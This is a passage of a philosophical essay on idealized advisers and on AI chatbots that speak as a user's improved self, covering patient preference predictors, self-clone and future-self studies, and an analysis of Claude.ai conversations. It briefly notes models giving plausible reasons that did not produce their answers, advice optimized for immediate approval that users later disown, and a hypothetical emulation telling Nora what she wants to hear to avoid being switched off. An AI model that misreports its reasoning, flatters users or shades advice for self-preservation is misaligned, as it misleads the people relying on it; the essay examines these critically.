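Carlsmith examines three ways to decide which process of idealization counts. One is to find a process that is best regardless of what the person thinks, and the obvious candidate is full information. It corrects simple mistakes, as when a man tries to make his puppy happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. Carlsmith points out that most other examples are less simple. A woman with a sadistic wish to see a colleague fail also wishes she didn't have it, and learning more facts won't settle which wish should win. Learning facts in a different order may also lead to different values. Full information also seems an arbitrary standard when applied to other creatures, since someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog wouldn't consult a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as the dog.

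Another approach is to idealize a person through the process of reflection she actually favors. Carlsmith counts Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were as an example. This approach keeps the adviser more connected to the person than full information does, but people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else. It also lets a person's opinions about reflection override all her other concerns. If Nora trusted a method of reflection and then learned that it would make her give up her closest friendship, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

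The remaining option is to use the process the person would favor after idealization. This is circular unless something has already settled how to idealize her. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the process doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may approve of the brainwashing. There is also no natural point at which to stop adding checks. If ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years examining every step, he could still ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years.

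The different processes might agree. Carlsmith also thinks people can tolerate some disagreement, since hardly any of his plausible improved selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. Where nearly all of them agree, he can treat their agreement as a good reason. Nora's advisers disagree about the question that matters most, while Lonnie's do not.

### Deciding whom to heed

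Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide, at least in part, which of her hypothetical selves to listen to. She can still make mistakes about how to get what she values, but no improved self has authority over her merely because she would become that self under certain conditions. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could treat this as one more fact about himself and reject the villain's values. Similarly, Nora can treat her adviser's tenderness as a fact about what would happen to her and decide what to make of it.

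The view goes further than letting Nora appoint an adviser as her trustee, because she doesn't have to appoint anyone and can listen to an adviser on some questions but not others. The view also resembles Rosati's picture of people as self-inventors.

Carlsmith describes an adviser he does trust, a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. It is patient but not much smarter than he is, and it can't understand anything he couldn't. He trusts it more because of these limits. He then imagines giving it copies, new technology and a civilization of its own. At first he would still be inclined to defer to this civilization, but he would lose confidence as its members became harder to understand. Eventually, deciding whether they had gone wrong would feel more like making a choice than discovering something.

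One reader replied that people unsure of their values have the most to gain from deferring to a long process of reflection, while those with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for. Carlsmith found this plausible but thought that even unsure people might reasonably prefer modest kinds of idealization. The same reader noted that reflection is usually imagined in a world without urgency, illness or injustice, where a person might never form the commitments that real emergencies produce. An adviser could therefore become a stranger to the actual person without gaining any new feelings, simply by having unlimited time, as when Nora's adviser can spend a thousand years thinking about a relative who needs somebody this winter.

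Another reader objected when Carlsmith called the basic choice "infallible," since it would be odd to call a taste in food infallible. Carlsmith accepted that the word might be misleading, but added that these choices, unlike tastes, still feel as though they could go badly wrong. His view has trouble explaining that feeling. If Nora has all the facts and rejects the tender adviser, he can't say that she has overlooked a reason, nor can he say it of the woman who thinks she deserves nothing. He can only point out that this woman could listen to other versions of herself, including some who think better of her.

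## Who is advising you when an AI speaks as your improved self

Philosophers gave Nora imaginary advisers, so she had to work out for herself what a better-informed Nora would want. Today she could give a chatbot her emails and diaries and ask it to advise her as a wiser version of herself. Whether that advice has authority for her depends partly on where it comes from, and "your improved self" can refer to at least four different things.

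### Four things called an improved self

The hypothetical adviser is the one philosophers imagined. She doesn't exist, because the improvement never happens, and whether she counts as Nora matters little to whether Nora should listen to her. Her aims are whatever Nora's aims would become if Nora were improved, although somebody has to choose the changes. Full-information accounts treat her verdict as authoritative, which Rosati disputes.

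A prediction is someone's estimate of what the hypothetical adviser would want, and it depends on the data and methods the forecaster chooses. The prediction is about Nora, but it is neither her nor the adviser. If the hypothetical adviser's wishes would give Nora a reason, she can learn of that reason from an accurate prediction, but the prediction doesn't give her an additional one.

When an AI speaks as "a wiser Nora", a language model is playing a character. Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and suitable prompts can make them adopt an endless variety of personas (Shanahan 2025). A forecaster might say that there is a 60 percent chance that an informed Nora would want the career. The character says "I want you to take the job" and leaves out the 40 percent chance that an informed Nora would not want it. The company that trained the model, the person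 who wrote the character's instructions and Nora's own messages all influence what the character says. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is speaking through it. Its verdict can have authority for Nora if it rests on a good prediction or gives her a good argument, but a convincing performance doesn't guarantee either.

An emulation would be a running copy of Nora's whole mind that engineers had improved. Nobody can make one yet. If a computer program can be conscious, the emulation would probably be someone with Nora's memories and aims that grew out of hers. She wouldn't be Nora on biological accounts of identity, and on psychological accounts the original Nora would have at least as good a claim to being Nora. An emulation would be excellent evidence of what an improved Nora wants. Nora could still reject the emulation's advice if the engineers had added a tenderness that Nora doesn't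 want.

Most existing attempts to simulate particular people aim for likeness. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, call AI models that emulate real people, living or dead, "digital duplicates". *Who are you?* (2026) distinguishes replicas, which reproduce someone's voice and reasoning, from tools that developers customize for that person, and describes testing a replica on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. Friends can say when a replica sounds wrong, but nobody has met the improved Nora. If a simulated adviser says something Nora would never say, her friends can't tell whether it is a mistake or an improvement.

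### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors face a practical version of this problem when a patient can't speak for herself. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Relatives are often supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. But according to studies the paper cites, when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, they guess the patient's choice only slightly better than chance.

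In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor of patients' treatment preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to use large surveys to find how these preferences relate to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics thought this ignored the patient as an individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that the predictor threatens her autonomy, since decisions about her treatment should reflect her own values, not correlations across a population.

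Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized version, the P4. Developers would further train a language model on material about one patient, such as her emails, health records, social media posts or questionnaire answers. They could give the medical material more weight by training on it more often. Doctors and relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin" about the decision they faced. The model would also estimate how sure the patient was of her preferences and how much she would want her family involved. A patient might object to predictions based on certain sources, such as her social media posts, so under the proposal, patients could choose the sources or decline to have a P4 at all.

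Some critics argue that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of a relative who reports what the patient told him. That seems right when the only question is what the patient wanted. But when an adviser tells someone to change her life, she has to judge whether the reasons are good. A predictor could help with this too if it cited its evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which a predictor cites a 1990 email about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke. The man who wrote the email said he would never want doctors to keep him alive in that state. His family could then ask whether the email expressed a lasting conviction or only his sadness that day.

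The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. Starke and Jox, who had criticized the P4, later worked on a related prototype with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 percent, which its developers describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. If relatives often come close to that figure on yes-or-no questions, they do better than "slightly more often than chance" suggests, and a predictor has less room to improve on them. Earp and colleagues also cite interview-based simulations of 1,052 people, which matched the people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a relative score, so if people repeated 80 percent of their own answers, the simulations would have matched 68 percent.

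Schwan asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. They think that if a patient refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs once she has lost the capacity to decide. The P4 would therefore be a modestly idealized adviser, without the patient's irrational fears and momentary lapses. But someone has to decide which of her attitudes are fears and which are values. A developer who regarded Nora's bluntness as a psychological barrier could remove it in the same way, producing the tender adviser.

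Errors are also harder to find when an AI predicts a person's deeper values rather than what she would say she wants. Researchers can test predictions of what people would say by asking them what they would want in a hypothetical situation and comparing the answers with the predictions. But when a prediction about someone's deeper values differs from her answer, the comparison doesn't show whether the prediction or the answer is wrong.

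### Whether anyone is playing the wiser Nora

A predictor could print a percentage, but a chatbot that speaks as Nora's improved self sounds like a person. Shanahan observes that even users who know how these systems work find it increasingly hard to resist the feeling that they are dealing with another mind. That feeling might make Nora more likely to follow the advice, but it isn't a reason for her to follow it.

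Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion in such a conversation is an illusion. One reply may come from a data center in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, and only the written record of the conversation connects them. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) answer that the companion exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each form expectations about the other and revise them. Following Daniel Dennett, they hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing these to it is the best way to predict what it does.

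Keeling and Street compare chatbots with the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what happens by thinking about what the queen wants. But he can do as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going, and this also works when Roberta steps out of character. So he doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own. Keeling and Street doubt that a language model has a unified mind like Roberta's, which leaves the character's mind as the best explanation of what the chatbot says. They also contrast chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who made separate predictions about Wilson would have no reason to agree, whereas two users can check their predictions against what a character says.

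Keeling and Street claim only that such minds are plausible, and they don't argue for Dennett's view. A skeptic could point out that readers predict what a detective in a novel will do by thinking about what he wants, without believing that he exists. Keeling and Street could answer that an author's mind explains the detective's behavior, while on their view the chatbot's character has no such author.

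Even if Keeling and Street are right, the mind they describe isn't an improved Nora's. Two users might agree that the character is reliably tender, but this wouldn't show that Nora would be tender if she knew more. The psychological continuity they defend connects the character's earlier and later states within a conversation, as when a scolding makes it more apologetic. Nora's emails may also connect the character to her past, but a biographer who has read them has the same kind of connection to her, and nobody would say that the biographer is Nora.

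According to the announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, David Chalmers thinks that people are talking to something that is at least a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes it to be a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though machines around the world maintain it. On this view, if Nora starts a new conversation on Tuesday that doesn't include Monday's, she is consulting a new adviser. This is awkward for her because the two advisers may disagree, and neither has a better claim to be the improved Nora. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of these exchanges and neglecting phenomenology, or what experience is like. But the mechanics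 matter a great deal to Nora because they affect whether she would get the same advice twice.

### A diary, a stranger or an instrument

One view is that a simulated adviser is an extension of Nora, like a diary that can reply. People already use diaries to find out what they think, and few would regard last year's entries as somebody else's opinions. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Their example was Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on his notebook as other people rely on their brains. Nora's adviser might likewise remind her of a promise she made ten years ago and has forgotten. If Keeling and Street are right that the user and the model create the character together, Nora also helps determine what her adviser says.

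But Otto's notebook records things he believed when he wrote them down. Clark and Chalmers mentioned this earlier endorsement as a reason for counting the notebook as part of his memory, though they weren't sure it was necessary. A simulated adviser resembles the notebook when it quotes Nora's diary, but not when it tells her to give up her career, because she has never accepted that advice. She could make it hers by considering it and agreeing. Ballantyne and Style propose something similar for patients, and Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion. A P4 could draft a patient's advance instructions while she can still correct and approve them.

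An ordinary diary contains only Nora's own mistakes, but a diary that answers can also mislead her in new ways. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, calls a chatbot an "algorithmic mirror" because people may use its descriptions of them to understand themselves. He warns that an unfounded interpretation or constant agreement can reinforce a false self-image.

Another view is that Nora's adviser is someone else's product and she should treat it as another party. Its makers choose the model, decide what "improved" means and may want her to keep paying for the service. The model also picks up tendencies from its training text. Starke and Jox worried that a patient's predictor might fall back on the opinions most common in its training data, and Earp and colleagues reply that only testing can show how far this would happen. So perhaps Nora should treat her adviser like a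 stranger who has read her letters. He may be perceptive, but she would want to know who sent him. This view doesn't require the chatbot to have a mind. Denis uses the term "functional otherness" for a chatbot's ability to contribute something different, such as an unexpected objection, without being another subject.

Nora could also regard the adviser as nobody, and its words as evidence about herself. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, understands chatbots through make-believe and connects the study of them with that of scientific instruments. Nora can play along with a character and still treat its output like an instrument reading. She then doesn't have to settle whether chatbots have minds. This approach also fits the P4, which Earp and colleagues describe as a source of information for people to weigh with everything else they know.

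However, some of what a chatbot tells Nora isn't evidence about her. For example, it might point out that her relative has two sons nearby who could share the care, which is relevant whoever mentions it. Denis similarly argues that conversations with chatbots are real because an objection can change how someone thinks, though he denies that this gives the system any authority about what is true.

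When the adviser claims to know what an improved Nora would want, I would put the instrument view first, because the claim is no stronger than the evidence behind it. But to assess that evidence, Nora has to ask the same questions she would ask about a stranger.

### Nora's adviser tells her to give up her career

Suppose Nora asks a simulated adviser to help her choose between the career and the years of care. It answers in the first person, in a voice like hers, and says she should give up the career. Rosati's test has one condition on the idealized adviser and one on the actual Nora.

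The condition on the adviser is about what Nora herself would want for her actual self if she were idealized. A chatbot's message can be at most evidence that this condition holds. Nora could check the chatbot's reliability on questions whose answers she will discover, such as whether she would enjoy a certain book. A good record would support its predictions about what she would want after learning a few more facts, but it would give much weaker support to predictions about what she would want after changes that nobody has observed in her.

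The condition on Nora is that she would care, when calm and thinking clearly, about what she would want under that idealization. She can check this herself, but only if she knows which idealization the adviser is supposed to represent. "A wiser Nora" could mean a Nora with more facts, whose wishes she cares about, or a more tender Nora, whose wishes she doesn't care about. Her reaction may not count if she has it at two in the morning after an hour of sympathetic conversation, or if the adviser's makers have published its instructions and she hasn't read them.

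The same advice could have come about in several ways:

- The chatbot found evidence in her medical records that the job would ruin her health.
- It found an old email in which she promised to look after her relative.
- The company had instructed all its advisers to put relationships before work.
- Nothing in her file was relevant, and the model gave the answer most common in its training data.

The news about her health gives Nora a reason to refuse the job, and a doctor could confirm it. The promise gives her a reason if she still stands by it. The company's instructions and the most common answer reflect only what other people think a better Nora would do.

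Nora would therefore need to know what material the adviser used and how old it was. Rahimzadeh, one of the P4's critics, observes that people often post only the version of their lives they want others to see. A model trained on Nora's posts might imitate a version of her that is improved in a sense, but that she made for an audience. She would also need to know what the makers changed to turn a likeness of her into an improvement, and why.

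She could learn some of this by experiment. Suppose she asks the question in a hundred new conversations, and the adviser tells her to give up the career in 80 of them. She then removes her file of diaries and emails, keeps the same instructions, and asks another hundred times. If she gets that advice in 78 conversations, the file has made almost no difference. If she gets it in only 20, the advice clearly depends on something about her. She should also vary the wording, since Sharadin pointed out in the debate about the P4 that politeness and word choice can change a model's answers. Asking the adviser for its reasons is less useful than it seems, because a model can write a plausible reason that played no part in producing its answer.

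Advice that doesn't depend on Nora's file may still be good. Any competent adviser would warn Lonnie not to drink the milk, no matter whose diaries it had read. But Nora couldn't accept such advice on the ground that it came from her better self. For the advice to count as hers, it should depend on her concerns, and when thinking clearly, she should be able to accept any changes the makers made to those concerns.

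### Taking advice and handing over the decision

Nora is taking advice if she considers the adviser's verdict and then decides, but she is letting the adviser decide for her if its verdict takes effect without her considering it. This happens, for instance, if she gives it access to her email and it turns down the job. Under Rosati's test, Nora's own reaction matters, and she can't act on that reaction if she learns of the verdict too late.

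Nora may have good reasons to delegate some decisions, such as being busy or knowing that she chooses badly under pressure. But the adviser's power would then come from her appointing it, as a trustee's does. A trustee can sell her house because she signed a document, even if he is nothing like her, and the sale can be valid and still bad for her. Calling the adviser her improved self hides its need for her permission, because people don't usually think they need permission to run their own lives.

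Advice can also turn into a decision without anyone intending it. Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to remain responsible for treatment, with the P4 as one source of evidence. Their critics expect families to find it hard to resist a tool that seems to offer a direct, quantitative answer, or to feel they have to prove it wrong. In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound confident whatever the real uncertainty, and suggest having the P4 report a confidence level. They add that families can choose not to consider the output. This would protect families who made that choice before seeing the prediction, but it would be much harder to disregard once they knew it.

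Handing over the decision is easier to justify for S than for Nora. Nobody can ask S whether she cares what her digital twin would choose, so other people have to decide for her, and even a mediocre prediction may be better than a guess. Nora can answer for herself, and if a prediction of her reaction conflicts with the one she has when thinking clearly, Rosati's test uses her actual reaction.

Delegation also makes it less clear who is responsible. Denis points out that a chatbot can produce a promise or an apology without being answerable for it. If Nora turned down the job herself and later regretted it, she could examine her own reasons. If the adviser turned it down, the company could say the adviser had only followed Nora's values, while Nora could say she had never made the choice.

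### When simulated selves deliberate for everyone

CEV would combine the improved wishes of all humankind. A town could try something similar on a small scale. Suppose it has to decide who should pay for the care of people like Nora's relative, and each resident sends a simulated improved self to the meeting. The simulations could take every document into account, and residents who were ill or at work would still be represented. Lange, building on an article by John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, writes about "collective scarcity", the limits that groups face in maintaining their size, cohesion and function. Duplicates might help a shrinking council keep going.

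But if only the simulations take part, the residents won't hear one another. At an ordinary meeting, Nora might listen to a neighbor describe caring for a dying parent, and then change her mind or at least understand why she lost the vote. The simulations may reach an agreement that the residents find as foreign as Nora finds her tender adviser. The residents also won't have promised anything, so if the simulated Nora volunteers an evening a week, the town still has to ask the real Nora.

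Idealization could also remove objections that the town needs to hear. A resident who is furious about years of neglect might have an improved self who has made peace with it. If the others had heard her anger, they might have asked what had happened to her.

The number of simulated voices could be misleading too. Suppose the question has a right answer and 101 residents, judging independently, are each right 60 percent of the time. A majority of them will be right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 simulations rely on the same model and always agree, and the model is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. The contrast would be less extreme in practice, because real neighbors influence one another and personal data would make the simulations differ somewhat. The town could avoid much of the loss by using the simulations beforehand, to show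 residents arguments they had missed, and then letting the residents discuss the question and vote themselves.

### What Nora might owe an emulated adviser

An emulation of an improved Nora might be able to make and keep her own promises. If she were conscious, she would also have moral claims. Switching her off after the consultation might be like killing someone, and running a thousand copies to compare their answers might wrong a thousand people. It is uncertain whether an emulation would be conscious, and Keeling and Street take no position on whether the characters in today's chatbots are conscious.

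The adviser's situation could also distort her advice. She would remember wanting the career, know that she could never have it, and perhaps know that Nora could switch her off. She might then tell Nora whatever Nora wanted to hear. A guarantee that she could keep running regardless of her advice would remove that motive, but Nora would then have created someone for the sake of one decision and would have to provide for her afterwards.

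## What experiments show when an AI speaks as a version of the user

Nobody can emulate an improved Nora yet, but researchers have asked people to read, hear or chat with language models that speak as versions of those people. These studies mostly measure engagement, meaning whether the voice moves people. Some also record what people objected to when the voice didn't move them, which helps in judging Rosati's claim that a person may have no reason to care what a changed version of herself wants.

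### Reading your own story in a better mood

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) studied cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique in which a person looks for a more constructive way to see a bad experience. In the summer of 2024, each of 28 participants, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, so that "I failed" might become "I am learning". Participants rated their feelings and the text before and after the rewriting. They then edited the new version while thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them.

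Most participants felt better afterwards. Negative feelings fell by an average of 0.61 on a five-point scale and emotional intensity by 1.39 on a ten-point scale, while positive feelings hardly changed. Their ratings of the text moved in different directions:

| Rating of the text (1 to 5) | Average change | Share who moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person I aspire to be | +0.61 | 54% |
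| Fits the person I am now | −1.29 | 68% |
| Feels like my own text | −1.93 | 79% |

These percentages correspond to 15, 19 and 22 people. At least six of the 28 must therefore have found the new text both closer to the person they hoped to be and further from the person they were.

In the interviews, some participants described the AI as a mirror reflecting their own thoughts, some as another self who was more positive or capable, and some as an outsider giving advice. Yang and colleagues think these descriptions depended on how closely the text resembled the participant. A close resemblance made people feel understood. A partial resemblance could motivate them if the other self seemed attainable, and discourage them if it didn't. When the text bore little resemblance to them, people judged it as they would a stranger's advice and often dismissed it.

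This broadly fits Rosati's argument, which leaves room for advisers whose traits a person aspires to. One participant said the rewritten text made it clearer who they wanted to be. Another complained that they already knew what to do, and the trouble was not wanting to do it or not being able to. The part about not wanting to is close to the actual Nora's complaint.

But the study is weak evidence for Rosati's explanation. The researchers didn't vary how much the text resembled each participant; they inferred resemblance from what people said. Someone who disliked a text for another reason might still have said "that isn't me." Many complaints were also about style or accuracy. Participants called the language robotic or too grand, and one corrected a passage where the model had misread the original story. A man whose visa kept him from visiting his family dismissed a suggestion about staying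 connected as "empty talk" because it ignored his situation. Rosati's objection is about an adviser who gets all of this right and still has concerns the person doesn't share.

The rewritten self was more cheerful than the participant but also knew less, since the model had only a short piece of writing to work from. In full-information accounts, the adviser knows more than the person being advised. Participants had also just been recalling something stressful, so they may not have been in the calm state in which Rosati thinks people should judge their own good.

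The study suggests that speaking as the user can make advice less welcome. One participant was open to suggestions from another voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". Another said encouragement would be easier to accept if the text addressed her as "you". Yang and colleagues recommend that programs address users as "you" when presenting perspectives far from their own, and let users help write any version of themselves that they aspire to be.

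### Clones and better versions

Designers of self-clones, which are chatbots that imitate their own users, also have to choose between a likeness and an improvement. For *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 mental health experts and 6 prospective users about designing self-clones for people with mild difficulties. In the resulting framework, designers decide whether a clone should mirror the user or be a variant of her. The researchers warn that a clone may reinforce a user's harmful beliefs about herself, and they cite research suggesting that it can cause discomfort when it contradicts her idea of who she is.

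Designers therefore face a practical version of the dilemma about Sally and her two advisers. A faithful clone of someone who thinks she deserves nothing may agree with her. A variant with more self-respect could disagree, but somebody has to decide that more self-respect is an improvement, and the user may not recognize herself in it. The interviews can reveal such problems in advance, but not how often users would have them.

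*Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested two versions of a self-clone that offered mental health support against a baseline chatbot. Motivation and acceptance were somewhat higher with the clones, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.261 and 0.060). People who accepted the chatbot more were also more engaged with it (correlation of 0.80). This doesn't show that resemblance caused the engagement, since someone who likes a chatbot is likely to rate it highly on both measures.

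One user said of their clone's advice, "I do give the best advice after all!" The user may be right to take credit if the clone had picked up their way of handling problems. But a language model composed the advice, and the user might have reacted the same way to sensible advice the model would have given anyone. Another user said the advice was exactly what they would do and had already done. A user can easily identify with such a clone but may learn little from it.

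Skills are a simpler case. In *AI Twin* (2026), 20 people practiced speaking English under several conditions, including one with a more fluent clone that had the learner's own voice. Thirteen chose the clone as the most motivating. One said that hearing good English in their own voice made them want to speak well. But some learners were sometimes discouraged by the gap between themselves and the clone.

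People who practice English presumably want to speak it better, so they already value the clone's fluency, and a teacher could check it. Neither is true of the tenderness of Nora's adviser. The clone is also closer to Smith's example model than to his advice model, because it shows the learner what to imitate. *PresentCoach* (2025) separates these roles in a program for practicing presentations, where an "Ideal Agent" gives a model performance and a coach comments on the user's own. Participants reported that the two roles were distinct and complementary. The division makes sense because a nervous beginner may not learn from a perfect performance what to work on next.

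### Talking to yourself at sixty

In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that speaks as the user at age sixty. People aged 18 to 30 first described their past, the people who mattered to them, and what they hoped for in work, money and family life. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, turned their answers into memories for the chatbot, and another program aged their photographs. Someone who hoped to teach biology in Boston could talk to a retired teacher who remembered helping a struggling student pass the class.

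The researchers analyzed the answers of 344 people in four groups. One group talked to their future selves for 10 to 30 minutes, one talked to a generic chatbot, one only answered the questions about their lives, and one did none of these. All of them filled in psychological questionnaires before and after, with seven-point scales:

| Group | People | Change in anxiety | Change in felt connection to future self |
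|---|---|---|---|
| Future self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 |
| Generic chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Life questions only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| None of these | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

The sense of connection rose significantly more in the future-self group than in any other. Answering the life questions alone raised it about half as much, so part of the effect may come from thinking about one's life and hopes. The difference in anxiety between the future-self and generic-chatbot groups was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), but the exact figure may be unreliable because the degrees of freedom reported for that analysis would fit 380 participants, not 344. Talking to a future self had no significant effect on optimism, self-esteem or how much people considered the future.

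The connection people felt in this study is different from the psychological continuity that Parfit discussed, because a person can feel closer to an imagined sixty-year-old self who will never exist than to the sixty-year-old she will become.

Participants said their future selves led different lives but seemed to have the same values. This is unsurprising, because the instructions to the model described someone who had succeeded in the user's chosen career and pursued the user's own life project. A real sixty-year-old who had once hoped to teach might have quit after two years and been glad of it. The chatbot is therefore a poor test of Rosati's objection, which concerns advisers whose values have changed. It also has no more information about the user's future than she does, and mostly presents her current hopes as memories.

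Later projects have extended the method. *Future You* (2025) compares future selves that communicate by text, by voice and through an avatar, and *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) examines how future selves influence decisions. Comparing the three forms doesn't by itself test whether the original advantage over a generic chatbot replicates.

Both of the later papers warn that nearly human characters can make people uncomfortable, and *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* adds that the discomfort is stronger when the character represents the user. Yang and colleagues cite research on self-clones in which statements that users didn't identify with could seem eerie or threaten their autonomy. But an adviser's eeriness is a poor guide to how much weight its advice deserves, since a slightly wrong face could put Nora off a sound warning about her health.

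Making an AI resemble the user more closely may not always increase engagement. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention research suggesting that people are more likely to carry out their intentions when they feel connected to their future selves but different from them. This fits the idea that people can be drawn to someone they would like to become, although the connection may matter more than the difference.

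### Being moved without being given a reason

Seeing an image of their future self can affect what people do, even without any advice. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a study in which bank customers who saw such images were 16 percent more likely to contribute to a retirement account. The images may have reminded customers of a reason to save that they already had, since most people will need money when they are old. But the images contained no information about the account, so they might also have led customers to contribute to a bad one.

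Familiarity can have a similar effect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. They analyzed results from 992 people in three groups. The first group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, the second's had a description of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. None of the chatbots claimed to be the user, but a simulated adviser would need the same kind of personal information.

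People noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, and people also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, the comparison can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. If the conversations were responsible, Nora might grow more attached to her adviser just by consulting it daily, even if it had never read her diaries.

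On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. However, the chatbot that relied on earlier conversations had none to draw on that day, and the researchers note that the difference may have come from the instructions both personalized chatbots received. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest in the questionnaire group, whose estimated gap shrank from 0.39 to about 0.19 points by the fifth day.

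Research on persuasion also shows mixed results for personalization. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and others (2025), who found that tailoring political arguments to individuals had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. They also cite Matz and others (2024), who found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. If the first result carries over to personal advice, a skillful generic chatbot might persuade Nora more than a clumsy one that knows her well.

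In an experiment by Landes and others, which Akbulut and colleagues also describe, participants rarely adopted a chatbot's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. This resistance may not help when the adviser's argument is good but its claim to speak for an improved Nora is false.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use by analyzing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, and two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. A language model rated whether each conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships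 and lifestyle, the topic closest to Nora's choice.

In 0.018 percent of all conversations, there were signs that a user had already acted in a way that didn't fit her values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, and then regretted it. The researchers' summaries include the complaint "it wasn't me", though their quotations are illustrative, not verbatim. These users had sent the chatbot's words under their own names, although it hadn't pretended to be them. Unlike Nora, who feels alienated from her adviser before she acts, they felt alienated only afterwards.

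These signs are imperfect, because a user who regrets a message may only be unhappy with the reply, and one who never returns to the conversation leaves no record of any regret. Still, the cases show that advice can engage someone when she uses it and lose its appeal when she thinks about it later.

Users' approval at the time of a conversation is a poor safeguard. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was much lower when there were signs that users had acted against their values. A company that used ratings collected straight after each conversation to improve its "wiser you" might therefore select for advice that people enjoy and later disown.

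### Does the voice say what the improved self would say?

These studies measure mood, motivation, resemblance, closeness and willingness to follow advice. None of them tests whether the AI says what an improved version of the user would say. A chatbot could do well on all of these measures and still be wrong about what the user would want if she knew more.

Researchers could test part of this by recruiting people who are about to spend a year caring for a relative. At the start, a simulated adviser predicts what each person, with a year's experience, would want for her present self. The researchers seal the prediction so that it can't influence her. After the year, they ask her what she would have wanted for her earlier self and compare her answer with the prediction.

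Researchers would also need to compare the simulated adviser's predictions with a simple one. If 70 percent of people said after a year that they would have wanted to give the care, a program that always predicted this would be right 70 percent of the time without using any information about individuals. The simulated adviser would have to do better than that to show that it had learned something about particular people. Predictions by close friends would be another useful comparison.

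This would test predictions about changes that really happen to people. It couldn't test what Nora would want after experiencing every life open to her, because nobody can do that. An accurate prediction also wouldn't show that a year of care had improved her.

### An experiment on Rosati's claim

Another experiment could test what makes people care about such an adviser. Existing studies tend to vary the adviser's resemblance to the person, the quality of the advice, and the label "this is you" together, so the experiment would have to vary each one separately. The relevant resemblance is in what the person and the adviser care about, so the writing style should stay the same throughout.

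A week beforehand, participants would describe several decisions they face. They would also go through a list of concerns and mark which ones they have, which they would like to have, and which they don't want. If Nora took part, she would mark tenderness as unwanted. She would then read recommendations from several advisers, which the researchers would vary in three ways:

- **Resemblance:** the adviser argues from a concern Nora has, such as her health, or from one she has rejected, such as tenderness.
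- **Quality:** the facts in the advice are correct, or they include a mistake that matters, such as the wrong working hours.
- **Label:** the adviser is "you, if you knew more and had these concerns", or a stranger with the same knowledge and concerns.

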